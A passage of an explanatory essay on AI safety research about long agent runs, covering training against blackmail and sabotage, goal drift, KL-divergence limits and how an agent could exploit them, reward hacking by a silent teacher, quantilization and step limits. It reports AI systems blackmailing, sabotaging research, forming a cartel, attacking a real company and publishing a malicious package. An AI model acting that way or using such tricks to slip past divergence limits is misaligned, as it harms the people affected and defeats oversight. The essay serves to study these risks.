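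*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of conversations with users in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for chatbots. As an agent with an email account, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction in which AIs turn on people. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The findings are good evidence that conduct can fail to carry over even between two fairly common uses of the same model.

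The obvious remedy was to train on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal unethically, kept the responses in which it didn't, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
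|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar cases, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first attempt helped little, although every example showed an AI refusing a temptation very similar to those in the tests. Examples in which the AI also discussed its values worked much better. The last row matters most for new states, because in that data a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so it never has to act or resist a temptation itself. The advice data produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

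This depended on more than the topic. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests, barely less often than it did with no extra training.

They also ran a separate automated audit that covered a much wider range of misconduct. Training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misconduct in that audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. A developer who looked only at the three tests would have thought the two models about equally safe. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. It had trained on cases like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such cases.

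Other kinds of indirect training also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Adding tools to practice conversations improved behavior too, even though the model didn't need them.

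These results bear on the argument over Soares's essay, and they are encouraging for people who think an AI can come to value honesty. Copying good behaviour gave the model something like a reflex, which barely worked even in similar cases, while learning the reasons for that behaviour also helped in less similar ones. But a model can learn to write good ethical reasoning without being motivated by it, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work. They also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they haven't tested.

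*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence that improvements can carry over. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for only about 30 minutes. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the team didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. That is a serious omission for long runs, because developers use such training to teach agents to keep going until a job is done.

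By the end of 2026, Anthropic's assessment was more guarded. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, in which the obvious method failed to carry over and a less obvious one succeeded, but it suggests that the better methods haven't solved the problem in practice.

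Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder for developers to see whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. The interpretability team now works on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. Soares's story is also a warning about this approach, because the AI's internal mechanism against deception failed once the same problem appeared in a different form.

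### What happens late in a long run

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about long runs. In the blackmail test, researchers wrote the emails, the threat and the temptation, and the model encountered them fresh. An agent that reaches a dilemma after 1,000 steps has a history full of its own actions, and may have spent hours on a plan that the right choice would ruin. A multi-turn audit comes closer but is still far shorter than a day's work.

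An agent that rarely misbehaves in short tests can also be likely to misbehave at some point in a long run. A perfect score on 300 tests can't confidently rule out a 1% failure rate, because a model that misbehaves in 1% of dilemmas has about a 5% chance of passing them all. If an agent with that rate met 50 dilemmas in a run and its choices were independent, it would misbehave at least once in about 40% of runs. The figure would be much lower if the agent tended to behave either well or badly throughout a run. If one bad choice made the next more likely, as one wrong sum did in the running-total experiments, the share of runs with misconduct wouldn't rise, but those runs would contain more of it.

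Researchers have directly measured one part of this question, *goal drift*, which is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. In 2025, Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job and then exposed them to pressure from competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. As their inputs grew longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in the text, and this tendency correlated with drift.

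A 2026 follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer models mostly kept to their goals in the same simulation, even under pressure. This is good evidence that a long history doesn't by itself make a capable model less likely to follow its instructions. But many of the same models drifted when researchers started them partway through a run in which a weaker agent had already drifted from its goal. Their steadiness apparently depended on a history of good conduct, which an agent no longer has once it has made mistakes.

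Keeping to a goal is also different from behaving well. The vending-machine agent that organised a cartel was still trying to maximise its bank balance, as instructed, so it would have scored well on a test for goal drift. In the cybersecurity tests, too, the models did most of their damage while pursuing their assigned tasks. Goal-drift tests can show whether an agent is still pursuing its task after a long run, but they don't measure what it will do to complete that task.

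The finding about inherited drift matters most when developers split long jobs between agents or let one agent continue from another's notes. If the first agent has started cutting corners, replacing it with a better-behaved model may not restore good conduct, because the new model begins in a state the first agent created.

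## Do limits on each step still hold over a long run?

If developers can't rely on an agent to behave well in new states, they can try to keep its actions close to those of a policy they trust. They usually do this with a KL penalty. During reinforcement learning, the penalty reduces the agent's task reward for every nat by which it diverges from a base policy, normally the language model before this training.

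A limit on each step can allow a large total divergence over a long run, because the divergences add up. A limit on the whole run is better, but it still allows more than it seems to. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent can guarantee any outcome that the base policy's own choices produce at least once in 22,000 runs. And because KL divergence is an average, the agent can exceed the limit in some runs if it doesn't diverge in others. For example, without feedback, random picks open the 20-stage lock once in 10²⁰ runs. Opening it every time takes 46 nats, but an agent limited to 10 could still open it in about 23% of its runs.

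With feedback, an agent can open the lock with much less divergence. Suppose a person picks options at random and has a 2% chance of giving up after each try. That person opens the lock about once in 40 runs. An agent that picks the same way but never gives up opens it every time, and its total divergence from the person's behavior is about 4 nats.

### What an imitator can't rule out

These figures assume that the base policy behaves exactly like the people the developers trust. In practice, it is a network trained to predict those people, and its predictions are always somewhat uncertain. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an agent can exploit this uncertainty.

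Suppose the people never press a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1% because it had too little training data to rule it out. Training reduces the divergence of the people from the imitator, which is already only 0.01 nats. But an agent that always presses the button has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, well within a budget of 10 nats, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

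The paper's main theorem shows how much probability an ideal imitator assigns to behaviour like this. The imitator considers every computer program that might be producing the people's actions. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight, and then shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

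The theorem applies once an event that is simple to describe happens for the first time. From then on, some policy with nearly the highest possible score lies within a small KL divergence of the imitator, no matter how safe the imitated people were.

In symbols, let ξ be the imitator, U the score, h the history so far and E the event that has just happened for the first time. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. For any target v below the highest expected score, there is a policy π that expects to score more than v and satisfies

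$$D(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \;<\; \big[K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d\big]\ln 2$$

The divergence covers the whole of the remaining run, and d is a small constant. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which makes the limit about twice as loose. The proof supports the tighter version.)

The proof pairs any program that models a group of office workers with a second program that does exactly the same until E happens, then searches for a high-scoring policy and follows it. E could be the first day the company has a new name. The second program is longer only by the code that describes E, the score, the target and the search. If that code takes 50 bits, the second program starts with 2⁻⁵⁰ of the original's weight.

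Both programs make identical predictions until the company changes its name, so no amount of data about the workers before then changes the ratio between their weights. The same is true of every such pair, so when the name changes, at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of the imitator's total weight is on the high-scoring policy. The imitator therefore assigns any series of actions at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability that this policy assigns it, which limits the divergence to at most 50 ln 2, or about 35 nats.

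This amount counts only once, so the limit is 35 nats whether the run continues for 100 steps or a million. Over a million steps, that averages 0.000035 nats per step.

The term K(vξ(h)) can be kept small even though it involves the probability of the entire history, because v can be any value below the maximum and so can be chosen to make the product a simple number. If the history has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, writing down the exponent takes about 20 bits plus a little overhead, and roughly seven more bits bring v within about 1% of the maximum.

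More data about the people helps surprisingly little. It rules out some simple events as triggers, because an event that has already happened can no longer be the trigger. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching step one trillion is an event with a very short description. They compare the problem with that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that their huge datasets don't contain.

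### From high scores to harm

The theorem is about scores, and it implies danger only under further assumptions. Getting a near-maximal score must be harmful, as it would be if the agent could do so only by seizing control of its own reward. The agent must also be able to find the policy that achieves such a score, and its budget must be large enough to allow the switch to that policy.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic. They argue that it models extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry people who build increasingly careful systems. This is a fair warning about future systems, but it doesn't show that today's networks have the problem. A network that predicts the office workers will carry on as before is less open-minded than the ideal imitator, and safer in this respect.

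Readers debated a related point on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One thought that if an agent can work out what would earn reward in a new situation, it can probably also work out what normal behaviour would be there. Another replied that rewards generalise to new situations better than behaviour does, since people would gladly reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps towards it themselves.

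Replacing KL divergence with another measure may not help. Cohen and colleagues also consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same event. A limit of 1% on this distance would let an agent pursue its score without restraint in 1% of runs, even if the base policy imitated the people perfectly. A finite KL budget at least rules out anything the base policy gives zero probability.

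### A budget spent on silence

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent built on Mixtral wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small language model rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

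The agent was limited to a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Most developers instead subtract a fixed amount of reward for each nat, but the researchers couldn't get this to work. Once the agent found a strategy that scored well, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few turns to establish a pattern of mutual silence. Mixtral then assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget, much as a phrase in a repetition loop becomes more probable each time. The agent also used part of the budget once to switch from double to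 single spacing, which made room for more exchanges. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but the agent still used almost all of them trying.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of conversations. It usually preferred the teacher with the smaller budget:

| Comparison | Preferred as better | Rated more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
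| Unmodified model against 20-nat agent | Unmodified model, 88.7% | Unmodified model, 96.0% |
| Unmodified model against 10-nat agent | Unmodified model, 84.7% | Unmodified model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

They then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the divergence allowed per token, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the larger budget, but the share of empty replies from the teacher stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence of a run rather than the average per token.

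Cohen and colleagues think the agent went further from human teachers than its budget suggests. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to one conversation in about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student who says, "I didn't want to bother you." This is plausible, but nobody measured it. Mixtral presumably learned from web text that includes blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so some of the probability it gave to empty lines may have been accurate.

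The experiment is good evidence that an agent can use a modest budget to switch to a simple strategy and then keep to it while using little more of that budget. It is weaker evidence for the theorem. No unprecedented event triggered the switch, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high score. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and the training were too weak to produce the failure they predict, and the worst behavior they observed was condescension from the silent teacher. The evidence also comes from only six agents, after they discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

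### Do developers still use the penalty?

The conference version of the paper (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim that all cutting-edge language models have a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base policy. That claim was already too broad, because DAPO, an open recipe for training reasoning models that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in March 2025, omits the penalty on the grounds that such models are meant to move far from their starting point. ProRL, the long training run in which a small model learned to solve some new problems, kept a penalty but periodically replaced the base policy with a recent copy of the model.

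Resetting the base policy lets small departures add up from one copy to the next, as they can with a limit on each step. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* also distinguishes staying near the policy just before an update from staying near a fixed baseline. The companies with the strongest models publish little about these settings, so it is unclear how many of the leading models of 2026 had a penalty that tied them to a fixed base. Where developers have dropped that penalty, the theorem no longer describes their training, but they also have one less reason to expect an agent to stay near familiar behaviour.

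### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This requires a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it:

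$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in M_\alpha(h)} \nu(a \mid h)$$

Here M_α(h) is the set of models that still seem plausible after history h, and a smaller α keeps more models in it. Suppose three models put the probability that the person presses a button at 0%, 20% and 30%, and otherwise expect the person to wait. The imitator never presses the button, waits 70% of the time, and asks the person what to do the other 30%.

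As long as the correct model is in the set, no action can have a higher probability under the imitator than under the people. A KL budget measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people. The trick with the company's new name also stops working. The program that switches to a high-scoring policy can't add any probability to actions the people would never take, because the correct model gives those actions zero probability and the imitator can't exceed that.

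The guarantee requires the imitator's initial set of models to include the correct one, which is unrealistic for real people. If it does, the chance that the correct model ever drops out of the set is at most α/w, where w is the correct model's starting weight.

This approach requires someone to be available to answer questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer over time, with their total number growing at most as the two-thirds power of the run's length. A run 1,000 times as long might need 100 times as many. In a simulated travel agency, an imitator with about half a million models recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would leave if their recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for about 4% of recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

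The proven limits are far weaker than this performance. Under one theorem, events that the people would rarely cause remain unlikely when the imitator acts. But with the travel agency's settings, the theorem gives a useful limit only for events with a probability below about e^(−6×10¹⁹) under the people's policy. That limit covers things the people would never do, but not accidents they cause once in a million runs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether better limits are possible.

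In the lock example, the remedy works if the people never touch the last stage, because then the agent can't touch it either. But if the people might pick any of the ten options at every stage, the models' predictions agree about each pick and the agent has no reason to ask. It can then use its budget to persist, just as it could with a perfect copy of the people. The remedy corrects for gaps in what the imitator has learned, but it doesn't stop small departures from adding up within the budget.

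An agent that doesn't recognise its state as new is a harder case. In theory, the correct model distinguishes the new state from familiar ones, so its predictions differ from the other models' and the imitator asks for help. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model. Developers might substitute several networks trained on similar data, but these could all make the same mistake. If they had all learned hacking in simulations, they might all identify a real company's website as a practice target, as several Claude models did in 2026. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such a substitute where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

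A reader on LessWrong objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Cohen and colleagues largely accept this, and expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level but not the best an AI could achieve.

### Noticing that a state is unfamiliar

A more direct approach is to train agents to detect unfamiliar states and then act cautiously. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research programme on this. Its results suggest that caution is easier to teach than detection.

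In one experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent skilfully ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert. More sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, including one that compares several networks, did no better than asking the expert to take over at random at the start of a level.

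Two simple rules did best: asking when no action had a high probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second presumably works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so has more chances to ask. But this is good enough only because running to the wrong place does no damage in CoinRun, as Plaut points out.

Language-model agents were more responsive. Plaut and colleagues ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools, with and without instructions about when to quit. Detailed instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment didn't test a general reminder to be careful, which might have worked as well. The agent also has to be able to quit, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that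 lost its target couldn't.

Plaut's theoretical work covers mistakes that an agent can't undo. In one result, an agent learns to do nearly as well as a human mentor while asking for help less and less often. In another, the agent has no mentor and takes a safe default action whenever a state is too far from what it knows. Both results assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a state is. The result without a mentor also assumes that each state arrives independently of the ones before it, so it doesn't cover the central problem of long runs, which is that an agent's actions determine the states it meets.

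The lock shows why unfamiliarity is hard to measure. Its twentieth stage looks the same as its nineteenth, so an agent that compares what it sees with earlier stages gets no warning. To notice the difference, it would have to count the open stages and know that the count mattered. Detection protects even less when the agent misreads its state, because an agent that mistakes a live system for a simulation has no reason to ask for help or quit.

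### Choosing a destination instead of each step

Quantilizing at every step can multiply the probability of a harmful run because the agent makes many choices that each favor high-scoring actions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by having the agent choose once, at random, among high-scoring states, then go to that state and stay there. The paper addresses states where the observed reward is wrong. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

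Suppose k of N states have false rewards, and true rewards between 0 and 1 are spread so that plenty of states are good. If the agent picks at random from all states whose observed reward is above a well-chosen threshold, its average true reward in the long run is at least

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{k/N}\right)^2$$

If 0.1% of states have false rewards, this is about 0.94. Choosing at random among policies would not give the same protection. If 999 high-scoring policies lead to the shower and one leads to baking cakes, a robot that picks a policy at random almost always ends up in the shower, while a robot that picks between the two outcomes at random ends up there half the time.

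In a small simulated world with one false square and four good ones, a standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false square. Its observed reward averaged 0.92 and its true reward 0.01. The quantilizer, with a threshold of 0.8, averaged a true reward of 0.77, although this varied widely between runs. When there was only one good square, the quantilizer's true reward fell to 0.05. The method depends on good high-scoring states outnumbering bad ones.

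This is why the method does so well on the lock. Only one of the 10²⁰ settings opens it, so an agent that chooses at random among the top 10% of settings opens the lock about once in 10¹⁹ runs, even if that setting scores highest. The protection disappears if the score also rewards whatever is behind the lock, because most high-scoring destinations may then require opening it.

A more basic problem is that the agent in this theory visits every state before it chooses, so it would open the lock while exploring. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can always get back from any state, but a real agent can't undo the deletion of a company's only backups. Their version for tasks in which an agent can't stay in one state requires estimating the value of every possible policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

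The agent must also know which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can't see its state or gets a wrong signal about it. If a real website and a practice target look identical to an agent, it can't choose the practice target and avoid the real website.

### Limiting the number of steps

An outside program can count an agent's actions whether or not the agent understands its situation. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes that regulators use such a count. Developers can prevent an agent from taking obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action is harmless in normal conditions, but a long sequence of them can gradually make conditions unsafe, until one of them causes a disaster.

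Osogami proposes that an agent may take T steps without human intervention once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 steps carry very low risk. An agent that reaches the limit can consult a person and continue under careful supervision. The rule is based on actions because they are much easier to observe than the full state of the world. Ideally, a regulator would check whether each action was safe in the state where the agent took it, but Osogami argues that this is impractical for risks such as human extinction, because nobody can observe that full state or list everything that might trigger a catastrophe.

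The rule works if risk rises gradually. Suppose an agent tries random options on the 20-stage lock and learns after each try whether that option was right. It has about a 0.2% chance of opening the lock within 100 tries and a slightly better than even chance within 200. A regulator who extended the limit slowly would see some accidents long before they became common.

But if the agent gets no second tries and has to make 20 correct picks in a row, every run of 19 steps leaves the lock closed. The safety record is perfect, so the rule allows a twentieth step. An agent that knows the right picks, or has worked them out elsewhere, opens the lock on its first 20-step run. Osogami acknowledges the similar problem that an agent might behave well during tests and cause harm only later.

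Collecting the evidence would also take a long time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 10,000 ends badly, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without a bad outcome. Raising the limit from 100 steps to 2,347 one step at a time would take about 67 million runs. Larger jumps would need fewer runs but rely more heavily on the assumption that slightly longer runs are about as safe. Osogami intends the rule to slow developers down.

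It is also unclear what counts as a step. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and leaving out an agent's private reasoning. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to their combined actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to contribute to the same outcome without communicating.

In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, a limit of 1,000 actions would have interrupted Claude Mythos 5 before it published its malicious package, and Claude Opus 4.7 before it attacked the real company. The limit would not have stopped Mythos 5 from reaching the internet at action 30. It is also unclear what should happen after the interruption. Osogami's rule assumes that each sequence starts from conditions that would be normal without the agent. If a person approves the work and the agent continues for another 1,000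 actions, the count returns to zero, but the agent still has any accounts it opened and passwords it found.
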